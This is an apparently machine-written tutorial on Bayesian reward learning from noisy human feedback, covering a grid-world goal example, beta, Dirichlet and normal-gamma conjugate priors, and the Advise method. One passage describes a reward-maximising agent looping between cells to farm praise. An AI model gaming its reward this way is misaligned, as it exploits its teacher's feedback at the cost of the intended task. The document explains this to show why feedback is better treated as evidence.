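# Bayesian learning of reward from noisy human feedback using conjugate priors

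## Learning what a person wants from feedback that is sometimes wrong

Bayesian reward learning methods let a machine, usually called an agent, infer what a person wants from the person's reactions to its behaviour. The agent keeps a probability for each goal the person might have and revises them as reactions come in. People press the wrong button, lose attention and contradict themselves, so the agent also needs an estimate of how much to trust each reaction. Conjugate priors are families of probability distributions that simplify this revision, often to adding one to a count.

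Suppose an agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid. A person has picked one of the 25 cells as the goal, here the top right corner, without telling the agent which. The agent can step up, down, left or right, or stay put, and after each move the person says "right" or "wrong". About one answer in ten is a mistake. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues used such a grid with the same error rate in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, partly with recorded brain signals in place of spoken answers.

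The person who gives the feedback is the teacher. Each of the 25 possible goals is a candidate task, meaning a task the agent thinks the teacher may have in mind. A candidate task can take the form of a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes or actions the teacher wants more. On the grid, the reward function for a goal could assign 1 to standing on that cell and 0 to standing anywhere else. The agent can use a reward function to compute which moves are best, and then what feedback an error-free teacher would give. To keep the calculations simple, we call a move correct if it shortens the path to the goal or keeps the agent on the goal, and incorrect otherwise. The error rate ε is the probability that a piece of feedback contradicts the task the teacher has in mind, and in this example ε = 0.1.

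### Bayes' rule on the grid

Before the first answer, the agent has no reason to favour any cell, so each gets a probability of 1/25, or 0.04. This starting distribution is the prior. The likelihood of a task is the probability of the observed feedback if that task were the one the teacher meant. The posterior is the distribution after the agent has taken the feedback into account. Under Bayes' rule, a task's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood.

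P(task | feedback) = P(feedback | task) × P(task) / P(feedback)

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all 25 tasks, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent starts in the centre cell and steps one cell to the right. The step is correct for the ten goals in the two right-hand columns and incorrect for the other fifteen. If the teacher says the step was correct, the likelihood is 0.9 for each of the ten and 0.1 for each of the fifteen. The denominator in Bayes' rule is 0.04 × (10 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.1) = 0.42. The probability of each of the ten goals therefore rises from 0.04 to about 0.086, and that of each of the fifteen falls to just under 0.01. After the next answer, the agent repeats the calculation with these posteriors as the priors.

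Some goals take longer to tell apart than others. As Grizou and colleagues point out, the best routes to neighbouring cells are almost identical, so most moves should get the same feedback whichever of the two cells is the goal. Feedback on a sideways step can't distinguish between two goals in the same column.

### Why deleting contradicted tasks fails

A simpler procedure, which works very well when the teacher never errs, eliminates every task that an answer contradicts. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analysed a version in which the learner always asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Under certain conditions on the problem, the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Distinguishing 25 goals takes at least five questions, since four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most sixteen.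 The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the same logic for actions, where an agent given consistent feedback could keep the action the trainer confirms and eliminate the wrong ones.

Suppose the teacher makes one mistake. The agent correctly steps right from the centre, but the teacher says "wrong". An agent that deletes every goal inconsistent with the feedback removes all ten goals in columns 4 and 5, including the true one. Stepping back to the left is correct under all fifteen remaining goals, so the agent does that. The teacher, this time accurately, says "wrong" again, and the agent deletes those fifteen too, leaving no candidates. The table compares this with the posterior from Bayes' rule and includes two further accurate answers.

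| Move | Answer | Goals left after deleting | Columns 1–3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 25 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Column 3 to 4 | "wrong" (a slip) | 15 | 93.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Column 4 to 3 | "wrong" | 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Column 3 to 4 | "right" | 0 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Column 4 to 5 | "right" | 0 | 3.2% | 9.7% | 87.1% |

The wrong answer and the accurate answer after it cancel exactly, and two answers later the true column holds 87% of the probability. Deleting contradicted tasks is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with ε set to 0. A contradicted task then has a likelihood of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the later evidence. If the true error rate is 0.1, the real goal has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of surviving ten rounds of deletion and a 12% chance of surviving twenty.

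One fix is to ask each question several times and delete the hypotheses that disagree with the majority answer. Asking three times cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% but triples the number of questions. Nowak found it more efficient to reweight hypotheses, multiplying each one's weight by a larger factor when it agrees with the answer than when it disagrees. This method "does not eliminate hypotheses that disagree with the observed labels". The bound on how many questions the repeated-question method needs has an extra logarithmic factor. For a variant of the reweighting method, again under conditions on the problem, the chance of settling on a wrong hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of questions, provided the learner assumes an error rate higher than the true one. Both results require mistakes to be independent, which they are not when a teacher misremembers where the goal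 is and repeats the same wrong answer every time the agent asks.

### Three unknowns

The grid involves three unknowns that are easy to confuse, because the agent describes all of them with probabilities.

If the list of 25 possible tasks is complete, the teacher means exactly one of them, so a suitable way to represent uncertainty about which one is to give each task a probability, with the 25 probabilities summing to 1. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the probability should go to one task.

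The example has so far given the agent the teacher's error rate, ε = 0.1, which few real agents would know. An agent that does not know ε needs a probability distribution over the interval from 0 to 1, with higher density where a rate is more plausible. The usual choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose parameters act like counts of mistakes and correct answers. Beta(2, 18), for instance, has a mean of 0.1 and carries about as much weight as twenty previous answers, two of them mistakes. If the agent could tell whether each new answer was a mistake, it would only have to add 1 to a for a mistake or to b for a correct answer.

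Each action in each cell also has its own approval rate, which a beta distribution suits too. For example, "step right from the centre" and "step up from the corner" have separate rates. An agent can learn these rates by counting approvals, without a list of tasks. If it has a list, the task and the error rate together determine the approval rate. With an error rate of 0.1, the approval rate is 0.9 for a correct move and 0.1 for an incorrect one.

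Before any feedback, the probability that the teacher will say "right" to the first step is 0.42, the denominator calculated above. This is the probability of a single answer, not the step's approval rate. If the agent could repeat the step a hundred times, the teacher would approve about 90 times or about 10 times, depending on the goal.

*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, also distinguishes the teacher's accuracy from the agent's confidence in a particular answer. The grid teacher is accurate nine times in ten, but after the first step an answer of "right" is true with probability 0.86 and an answer of "wrong" with probability 0.93, because the step is bad for more of the possible goals than it is good for.

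### Forms of feedback and sources of error

Approval, the form used on the grid, marks a single action as right or wrong. Silence can also be informative. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues found that 125 of 227 trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and gave no response to incorrect ones. A rating scores a piece of behaviour on a scale, such as 1 to 5. A comparison picks the better of two options without showing how good either is.

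Bayes' rule handles different kinds of feedback in the same way, as long as each has a likelihood. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) defines likelihoods for comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and emergency stops, and multiplies them together to get one posterior over reward functions. This is valid if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function. The paper's tests used only simulated feedback.

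Errors have several causes. In a slip, the teacher knows the right answer but gives the other one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates this by flipping labels with probability ε. An inattentive teacher answers without looking properly, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the things that shift people's judgements. An ignorant teacher has no settled view but answers anyway. Behavioural scientists have documented this habit for sixty years, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). When there are several teachers, they may also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), agreement between expert raters on one of the qualities they judged was 0.087, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect.

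A single error rate describes slips well but describes other causes of wrong feedback less well. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts a simulated teacher who is unreliable only on close calls with one who gives wrong answers on easy and hard cases alike. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that the error rate differs from item to item. For example, people judge consistently when a chatbot reply ignores an explicit instruction, but not when they choose between a practical reply and an empathetic one. Error rates also differ from person to person, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to give each annotator a separate reliability parameter.

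Estimates of the overall error rate vary widely, from 1.44% to 47.77% across four public preference datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). A yes-or-no answer that is wrong 50% of the time carries no information, so if the top figure is right, that dataset is nearly worthless. More likely, the figure counts some honest differences of taste as errors. Choosing which annotators to trust can also change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

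### Feedback as evidence and feedback as reward

On the grid, the agent used each answer as evidence about a hidden goal. The traditional alternative is to convert each answer into a numerical reward, such as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and train the agent to maximize its total reward.

Treating praise as reward and treating it as evidence can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose the teacher praises every step towards the corner and is otherwise silent, and the run ends when the agent arrives. From the centre, the direct route takes four steps and earns four points. An agent that shuttles between the centre and the cell to its right earns a point on every other move, passes four points on its ninth move and can continue indefinitely. An agent that treats praise as evidence has no reason to go back, because the same feedback only makes the goals on the right more probable. If the teacher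 reliably scolds each backward step, this particular loop no longer gains points overall, so the danger depends on how people actually teach.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Participants watched virtual dogs take single steps in a small garden and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to the house and keep off the flower beds. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would have given a reward-seeking dog a reason to walk in circles. One six-step loop, through the flower beds and back to the start, earned +1.20 on average, on a scale where treats counted as 1. This is strong evidence against interpreting feedback as reward to be maximized, but it does not show that everyone marks actions as right or wrong. A cluster of 15 participants did roughly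 that. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, and an agent with the grid's likelihood would misinterpret their feedback.

Learners that treat feedback as evidence have also done better with human trainers. Loftin and colleagues asked people to teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Their Bayesian learner reached fully correct behaviour in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as a number to maximise. Only 71 of the 126 participants finished training at least one learner, and the task had twelve situations to learn.

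Griffith and colleagues got more mixed results in simulations. They compared Advise, their method for treating "right" and "wrong" as evidence about the best action, with reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the agent's ordinary reward. They scored each method by its gain over an agent without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With perfect feedback after every move, Advise gained more than reward shaping in both a small Pac-Man game (0.77 versus 0.54) and a version of Frogger (0.45 versus 0.11). When the simulated teacher answered half the time and was accurate 80% of the time, Advise still gained more in Frogger (0.22 versus 0.05) but less in Pac-Man (0.13 versus 0.17). Advise was also given the teacher's true accuracy, which an agent with a human teacher would have to estimate.

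A person's feedback may depend on the agent's past behaviour as well as on its current action and the goal. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog. The goal and the dog's third run, a safe but roundabout route, were the same for everyone, but its earlier runs differed. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog walk through forbidden cells gave the first step of the third run an average of +9.8. The average was −10.8 among those who had seen the dog take the best route, and −18.3 among those who had already seen the roundabout route twice. To interpret such feedback correctly, an agent needs a likelihood that takes its own recent behaviour into account.

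## How beta and other conjugate priors turn feedback into counts

Let θ be the approval rate for stepping right from the centre of the grid. If the agent takes this step ten times and gets approval seven times, θ is probably near 0.7, though 0.5 and 0.85 are plausible too. A beta distribution describes this range of plausible values, and the agent can update it by counting approvals and disapprovals.

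### The update, line by line

For a given θ, an approval has probability θ and a disapproval has probability 1 − θ. If the answers are independent given θ, the likelihood of a sequence with s approvals and f disapprovals is θ^s(1 − θ)^f.

P(answers | θ) = θ^s × (1 − θ)^f

The beta distribution with parameters a and b, both greater than 0, has the density

p(θ) = θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

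The constant B(a, b) makes the area under the curve equal to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and because both are products of powers of θ and 1 − θ, the exponents add. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

p(θ | answers) ∝ θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) × θ^s × (1 − θ)^f = θ^(a+s−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+f−1)

The result has the shape of a beta density with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. Only one constant gives that shape an area of 1, so the posterior is exactly Beta(a + s, b + f). The agent never has to compute the denominator in Bayes' rule, an integral over every possible θ. *Autodiscover* (2026), which describes a recommendation system that learns from "relevant" and "irrelevant" labels, calls this step "incrementing counters".

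Two formulas give the centre and spread of a beta distribution.

mean = a / (a + b)

variance = ab / ((a + b)² × (a + b + 1))

The mean is also the predictive probability that the next answer will be an approval, because the agent calculates that probability by averaging θ over its distribution.

Suppose the agent starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every approval rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Seven approvals and three disapprovals turn it into Beta(8, 4). The mean is 8/12, or 0.667. The variance is 32 / (144 × 13), or 0.0171, so the standard deviation is 0.131. About 95% of the probability lies between 0.39 and 0.89, so ten answers still leave the approval rate quite uncertain.

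### Order, batches and stopping

The agent could also update after every answer. A first approval turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(2, 1), and a disapproval then gives Beta(2, 2). Seven approvals and three disapprovals give Beta(8, 4) in any order. Raiffa and Schlaifer gave the general reason in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961): a conjugate prior combines with a sample in the same way as two samples combine with each other, which for yes-or-no answers means adding the counts.

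This assumes that the answers are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on how many approvals it contains and not on their order. Starting from Beta(1, 1), "right" followed by "wrong" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does "wrong" followed by "right". Exchangeable answers can still carry information about each other. Two approvals in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, more than the 1/4 they would have if each answer were an independent fair coin flip, because the first approval makes a high approval rate θ more plausible. Answers are exchangeable if θ stays fixed and the answers are independent given θ.

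The reason the teacher stopped usually doesn't matter either. A teacher who planned to give ten answers and one who decided to quit after the third disapproval lead to the same posterior if their counts are the same. Classical significance tests, by contrast, depend on the stopping rule. Raiffa and Schlaifer considered ten trials with two successes, the second on the last trial, and tested whether the success rate was at least one half. The p-value is 0.0547 if the experimenter fixed the number of trials in advance and 0.0195 if they fixed the number of successes, so the same data can fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The posterior does change if the decision to stop itself gives information about θ, as when a teacher walks out because the step is obviously wrong.

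If a teacher changes their mind, their answers are no longer exchangeable. Five approvals followed by five disapprovals give Beta(6, 6), as ten alternating answers would, although the first sequence suggests that the teacher now disapproves. One remedy is to let old counts decay. *BOTS* (2025) does this to track how often a language model succeeds at each of its training tasks, a rate that changes as the model learns. Before adding new successes and failures, the method moves the old counts part of the way back towards the prior. If an agent kept 90% of its accumulated evidence each time it added an answer, that evidence would level off at the equivalent of ten answers. The agent would adapt fairly quickly to a change of mind, but it could never become very sure of a stable rate.

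### The prior as imaginary answers

Real answers add to a and b, so the prior values of a and b act like counts of answers the agent has already received. After n = s + f real answers, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of approvals.

(a + s) / (a + b + n) = [(a + b) / (a + b + n)] × prior mean + [n / (a + b + n)] × (s / n)

The concentration, a + b, is the number of imaginary answers in the prior. Beta(1, 1) has a concentration of 2, so the weight on its prior mean after n answers is 2/(n + 2), which is one sixth after ten answers and about 6% after 31. This weight pulled the mean in the example from 0.7 to 0.667. Some people count a − 1 and b − 1 instead, so that a flat prior stands for no answers. These counts give the peak of the curve, (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), which is 0.7 for Beta(8, 4).

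In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) entered such a simple model in a competition where programs predict how an AI system will do on a benchmark after seeing between 0 and 31 of its results. The competition used the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, averaged over several amounts of data. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Their entry used a beta prior with a concentration of 2 and a mean taken from past public results, then updated it by counting the results it saw. It scored 0.188, about 25% below the constant guess, without reading the benchmark questions.

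Most of the method's accuracy seems to come from counting results. On a development set of 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, the Brier score was 0.253 before any results came in, slightly worse than guessing 0.5, and 0.174 after 31. When Ergun and colleagues reran the method with prior means from 0.1 to 0.9, the scores after 31 results all fell between 0.174 and 0.175. Averaged over all amounts of data, a uniform prior (0.1996) did as well as the prior fitted to 17.7 million public responses (0.2003). The prior's concentration mattered more than its mean. At a concentration of 32, the prior still has about half the weight after 31 results, and the score was 0.192. They had tuned the method on these same 79 pairings, so the results may overstate the benefit of the concentration they chose, 2, but a prior worth 32 answers would be slow to change on any data.

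Ergun and colleagues point out that a surprising answer can increase the variance, so more data don't always make the agent more certain. For example, a single disapproval turns Beta(9, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.090, into Beta(9, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.111. Before the answer arrives, though, the agent should expect the variance to fall, on average to exactly (a + b) / (a + b + 1) of its current value.

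### Choosing a prior when data are scarce

The table gives the posterior mean for the approval rate under three priors. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), comes from a rule designed to give the same conclusions whether one works with a probability or a rescaled version of it, such as the odds. Its density is highest near 0 and 1. The informative prior, Beta(9, 1), might suit an agent whose earlier experience suggests this teacher approves about nine in ten of its steps.

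| Approvals and disapprovals | Observed share | Uniform | Jeffreys | Beta(9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.923 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.692 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.800 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.718 |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give noticeably different estimates after three answers but nearly the same ones after a hundred. Both avoid a serious fault of the raw share of approvals, which is 0 after three disapprovals, as if approval were impossible. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* raises this objection and notes that the uniform prior leads to Laplace smoothing, which adds one to every count. Under the uniform prior, the posterior after n approvals and no disapprovals is Beta(n + 1, 1), and *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) emphasises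 that its mean, (n + 1)/(n + 2), approaches 1 but never reaches it. Ten approvals in a row give a mean of 0.917, with a 95% interval from 0.715 to 0.998.

The standard interval based on the normal approximation has zero width after ten approvals in a row. To measure how much this kind of failure matters for language model tests with few questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew success rates at random, simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 answers, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 answers, the standard 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the uniform-prior beta posterior came close to the stated level at every size. This test favored the beta method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior, but the beta intervals still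 generally did no worse than the standard ones when the rates came from other distributions. The Wilson interval, which is not Bayesian, also performed well in the main test, so accuracy alone is not enough reason to choose the beta posterior.

Under any weak prior, a few observations leave the agent far from certain. In *MDForge* (2026), a panel of experts votes on plans for molecular simulations, and the system counts how often each expert's vote agrees with the result, starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior. Each task has at most five results. An expert who is right all five times ends with a mean reliability of 0.857 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while one who is right three times out of five ends with 0.571 and 0.17. These ranges overlap considerably, so *MDForge* treats the counts as a mild correction to equal weighting rather than as settled estimates.

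An informative prior is useful if the information behind it is good. In the table, an agent with the Beta(9, 1) prior still expects approval 69% of the time after three straight disapprovals. Enough answers would correct this, but only if the agent keeps trying the action, and a prior can discourage it from doing so. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, proved that their trial-and-error learner can fail in this way. With two actions and a prior that is confident but wrong, it is likely to keep choosing the worse action indefinitely. The weight 2/(n + 2) does not shrink for the better action while its n stays at zero.

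A single beta distribution also can't express every reasonable opinion. On the grid, a step's approval rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, so an agent with a rough idea of the error rate should expect a value near one of those. No beta distribution has peaks at both, but a mixture can, and Fink (1997), *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors*, notes that mixtures of conjugate priors are themselves conjugate. The agent could start with equal weights on Beta(9, 1) and Beta(1, 9). After seven approvals and three disapprovals, the two parts become Beta(16, 4) and Beta(8, 12), and Bayes' rule shifts the weights to 39 to 1 in favour of the first. The predictive probability of an approval is then 0.79, compared with 0.667 under the uniform prior, because the agent now regards the three disapprovals as probable slips.

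### Several answers, ratings and rates

Other kinds of feedback have conjugate priors of their own, each with a similar update.

| Feedback | Unknown quantity | Conjugate prior | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Approval rate | Beta | Add the count of each answer |
| One of several answers | Probability of each answer | Dirichlet | Add the count of each answer |
| Ratings with a known spread | Average rating | Normal | Add precisions and take a weighted average |
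| Ratings with an unknown spread | Average and spread | Normal-gamma | As above, and add up squared deviations |
| Events over time | Events per hour | Gamma | Add the events and add the hours |

The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta to more than two answers. If the teacher can say "right", say "wrong" or stay silent, the agent might start from Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which gives each answer one imaginary count. After six approvals, one disapproval and three silences it has Dirichlet(7, 2, 4), and the predictive probabilities are 7/13, 2/13 and 4/13. Bowyer and colleagues use the four-way version for a classifier's true and false positives and negatives. Under a flat prior, the starting probability of approval depends on how many answers the agent distinguishes. It is 1/2 under Beta(1, 1), but 1/3 if the agent splits "not approved" into disapproval and silence and uses Dirichlet(1, 1, 1).

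If a teacher's ratings of a piece of behaviour are normally distributed around an unknown average with a known variance, the conjugate prior for that average is also normal. The update is simplest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The posterior precision is the prior precision plus the precision of each rating, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the ratings, weighted by precision. For example, with a prior mean of 3 on a five-point scale, a prior precision of 1, and four ratings of 5, 4, 5 and 4, each with a precision of 1, the posterior mean is (1 × 3 + 4 × 4.5) / 5 = 4.2. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. A more consistent teacher's ratings have a higher precision, so they move the agent's estimate further.

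An agent that doesn't know how much the ratings scatter can use the normal-gamma prior, which covers the average and the precision together. It has four parameters. The prior mean is m, and k is the number of imaginary ratings behind it. The other two, c and d, describe a gamma distribution for the precision, with d/c as a rough guess at the variance. After n ratings with average x̄, the updates are

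k → k + n

m → (km + nx̄) / (k + n)

c → c + n/2

d → d + ½ Σ(x − x̄)² + kn(x̄ − m)² / (2(k + n))

The last term raises the estimated spread when the ratings are far from the prior mean. With m = 3 and the other three parameters at 1, the same four ratings give k = 5, m = 4.2, c = 3 and d = 2.4. The estimate of the average is again 4.2, but its standard deviation is 0.49 instead of 0.45 because the agent also has to estimate the spread.

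Ma and Lee's learner uses Dirichlet priors for what happens after each action and normal or normal-gamma priors for rewards. They found that with the normal-gamma prior, the learner's measured uncertainty can shrink too quickly when rewards barely vary, and one of the conditions behind their performance guarantee may then fail. A teacher who gives everything a 4 could cause the same problem for an agent that learns from ratings. The normal model is also only an approximation for ratings, since it gives some probability to a 6 on a five-point scale. A Dirichlet prior over the five scores avoids that, but it ignores their order, so a run of 4s would be no more evidence for a 5 than for a 1.

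Gamma distributions suit feedback that arrives as events, such as a supervisor pressing an emergency stop. If stops occur independently at a constant rate and the prior is equivalent to two stops in two hours, then observing one stop in the next eight hours gives a posterior equivalent to three stops in ten hours. The posterior mean is 0.3 stops per hour, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

### Why these families exist

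Fink credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with first formalising conjugate priors. They were writing for business decision makers, who can't assign a separate probability to every possible level of demand for a product. They wanted families of priors that were easy to update, flexible enough to express the decision maker's beliefs, and simple enough to check against those beliefs. They thought it more likely than not that any particular formula in their book had already appeared in print.

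A conjugate prior is built from the likelihood, which normally gives the probability of data for a fixed parameter. The construction instead treats the unknown parameter as the variable and the summaries of the data as adjustable constants. For s yes answers and f no answers, the likelihood θ^s × (1 − θ)^f read this way is a beta density, up to a constant factor. The adjustable constants can also take values that no real sample could produce, and the prior remains just as convenient to use. This is why a prior can contain half an answer, as the Jeffreys prior does.

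The construction is useful when a few numbers summarise the data however much there is. Exponential families, which include all the likelihoods in the table above, have this property. In an exponential family, the probability of one observation x has the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) × exp(η(θ) × T(x) − A(θ))

T(x) is a summary of the observation, η(θ) is a rescaled version of the parameter, A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and h(x) does not involve θ. For a yes-or-no answer, with x = 1 for an approval and 0 for a disapproval, T(x) is x itself, η(θ) is log(θ/(1 − θ)) and A(θ) is −log(1 − θ). Multiplying the probabilities of n observations adds their exponents, so the part that involves θ becomes

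exp(η(θ) × ΣT(x) − n × A(θ))

The likelihood of θ depends on the feedback only through the total ΣT(x) and the number of observations n. A prior proportional to exp(η(θ) × t₀ − n₀ × A(θ)) has the same form, as if the agent had already seen n₀ observations with a total of t₀. Updating adds ΣT(x) to t₀ and n to n₀. When T(x) has several parts, as it does for ratings with an unknown spread, the agent sums each part separately.

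*Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families* (Diaconis and Ylvisaker, 1979) showed that these priors are the ones for which the posterior estimate of the mean is a linear function of the data. The weighted averages for approvals and ratings are examples. Under some technical conditions, only exponential families have fixed-size summaries that update by addition, but a few other likelihoods have conjugate priors with different updates. For example, if a teacher's scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown maximum, the agent needs only the number of scores and the highest one so far to learn the maximum, and it replaces the highest score whenever a higher one arrives.

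### Exact answers to the question the model poses

With a conjugate prior, the posterior is exact, and updating it takes almost no computation. Ergun and colleagues' complete program is 7,754 bytes and makes a prediction from 31 results in about 13 millionths of a second. A person can also inspect the agent's state. Beta(8, 4), for example, records a prior and ten answers. If one of those answers was recorded by mistake, subtracting 1 from the matching count removes it completely.

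Without conjugacy, an agent usually has to approximate the posterior and base every prediction on the approximation. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, points out that a method that is accurate enough by the end of the data may be too inaccurate earlier. Ohn proves that the total loss stays small if the approximation follows the exact posterior closely enough throughout. An agent that updates by counting already has the exact posterior, so it doesn't face this problem. Conjugate models also help people test approximate methods, because the exact answer is available for comparison. Fink did the reverse, using simulations to check the update formulas for single unknown quantities. For a Beta(3, 3) prior with four successes in five trials, for example, the simulation used 100,000 random draws.

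Conjugacy makes the update easy to compute, but it does not show that the prior or the likelihood is right. Fink warns against choosing a prior just because it is mathematically convenient, since it also has to describe what the person using it knows. The likelihood needs checking too, because collecting more answers will not fix a wrong one. If the answers are not independent, for example, the agent counts repeated evidence as new and becomes too confident. Even a correct model may estimate something other than the quantity that matters. Suppose a teacher says "right" to everything. After 100 answers about the step to the right, an agent that started with a uniform prior has a posterior of Beta(101, 1). Its mean of 0.99 is a good estimate of how often the teacher will approve the step, but it contains no information about where the goal is.

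## Weighing candidate tasks when the teacher's error rate is known

To learn where the goal is, the agent must compare the answers it received with those each candidate task predicts. This is easiest when the list of tasks is finite and the agent knows the teacher's error rate ε.

### Counting contradictions

As on the grid, the agent multiplies a task's weight by 1 − ε for each answer that agrees with the task's prediction and by ε for each answer that contradicts it. Suppose d of n answers contradict a task, and the teacher's mistakes are independent. Then

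weight = prior × (1 − ε)^(n − d) × ε^d

Dividing every weight by (1 − ε)^n, which is the same for all tasks, leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives

weight ∝ prior × (ε / (1 − ε))^d

The agent therefore only has to count how many answers contradict each task. With ε = 0.2, each contradiction divides a task's weight by 4. The four answers in the earlier grid example contradict the goals in columns 1–3 three times, those in column 4 twice and those in column 5 once. Column 5 therefore gets 70% of the probability, compared with 87% when ε = 0.1, while column 4 gets 17% and columns 1–3 together get 13%. Under a uniform prior, the goals with the fewest contradictions are the most probable for any ε below 0.5, and the exact value only determines by how much.

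The log-odds between two tasks is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. When the tasks predict different answers, the teacher's answer shifts the log-odds by ln((1 − ε)/ε) towards the task that predicted it, where ε is the teacher's error rate. At ε = 0.2 the shift is ln 4, or about 1.39. When the tasks predict the same answer, the log-odds do not change.

The table shows how quickly answers become less informative as the teacher becomes less reliable. The agent starts with even odds between two tasks that disagree about every move, and it stops when one is at least 99 times as probable as the other. The lead is the number of answers that support one task minus the number that support the other.

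| Error rate ε | Shift in log-odds per answer | Lead needed | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 12 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no lead is enough | no number is enough |

At ε = 0.5, each answer multiplies every task's weight by 0.5, so the posterior stays equal to the prior no matter how many answers the teacher gives. Above 0.5, an answer lowers the odds of the tasks it is consistent with relative to the others. If the agent knows the error rate, a teacher who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time.

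People make few mistakes on simple tasks, so each answer provides a lot of information. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues estimated error rates for people teaching the animated dog to chase rats. The rate was 8.5% among volunteers and 3.4% in one of the studies with paid online workers, so each answer would shift the log-odds by about 2.4 or 3.3, respectively. One participant reported "hitting the wrong buttons". The correct direction was visible on the screen, though, and error rates are probably higher when the teacher has to think about what is right.

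### Advise: judging one action at a time

In 2013, Griffith and colleagues applied this kind of update to single actions. For each action in each state of the game, their method, Advise, compares the hypothesis that the action is optimal with the hypothesis that it is not. It needs no list of goals. The teacher's consistency C is the probability that a label is accurate, so C = 1 − ε.

Suppose an action has r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. Their likelihood is C^r × (1 − C)^w if the action is optimal and (1 − C)^r × C^w if it is not. Dividing both by (C(1 − C))^w leaves C^Δ and (1 − C)^Δ, where Δ = r − w. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

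P(optimal | labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, the probability is 0.8 when "right" leads by one label, 0.94 when it leads by two and 0.985 when it leads by three. When "wrong" leads by one, it is 0.2. With C = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 for every Δ.

Seven "right" labels and three "wrong" ones give Δ = 4 and a probability of 0.996 that the action is optimal, given a teacher who is accurate 80% of the time. The beta posterior for the same labels, Beta(8, 4), has a mean of only 0.667, which is the probability that the next label will be "right". Because the formula depends only on Δ, 52 "right" labels and 48 "wrong" ones also give 0.996, although a teacher who is 80% accurate would almost never produce so even a split. An agent that takes C as given can't treat the split as a sign that C is wrong.

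In the version that Griffith and colleagues tested, each state has exactly one optimal action, so praise for one action is also evidence against the others. The weight of action a is then

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

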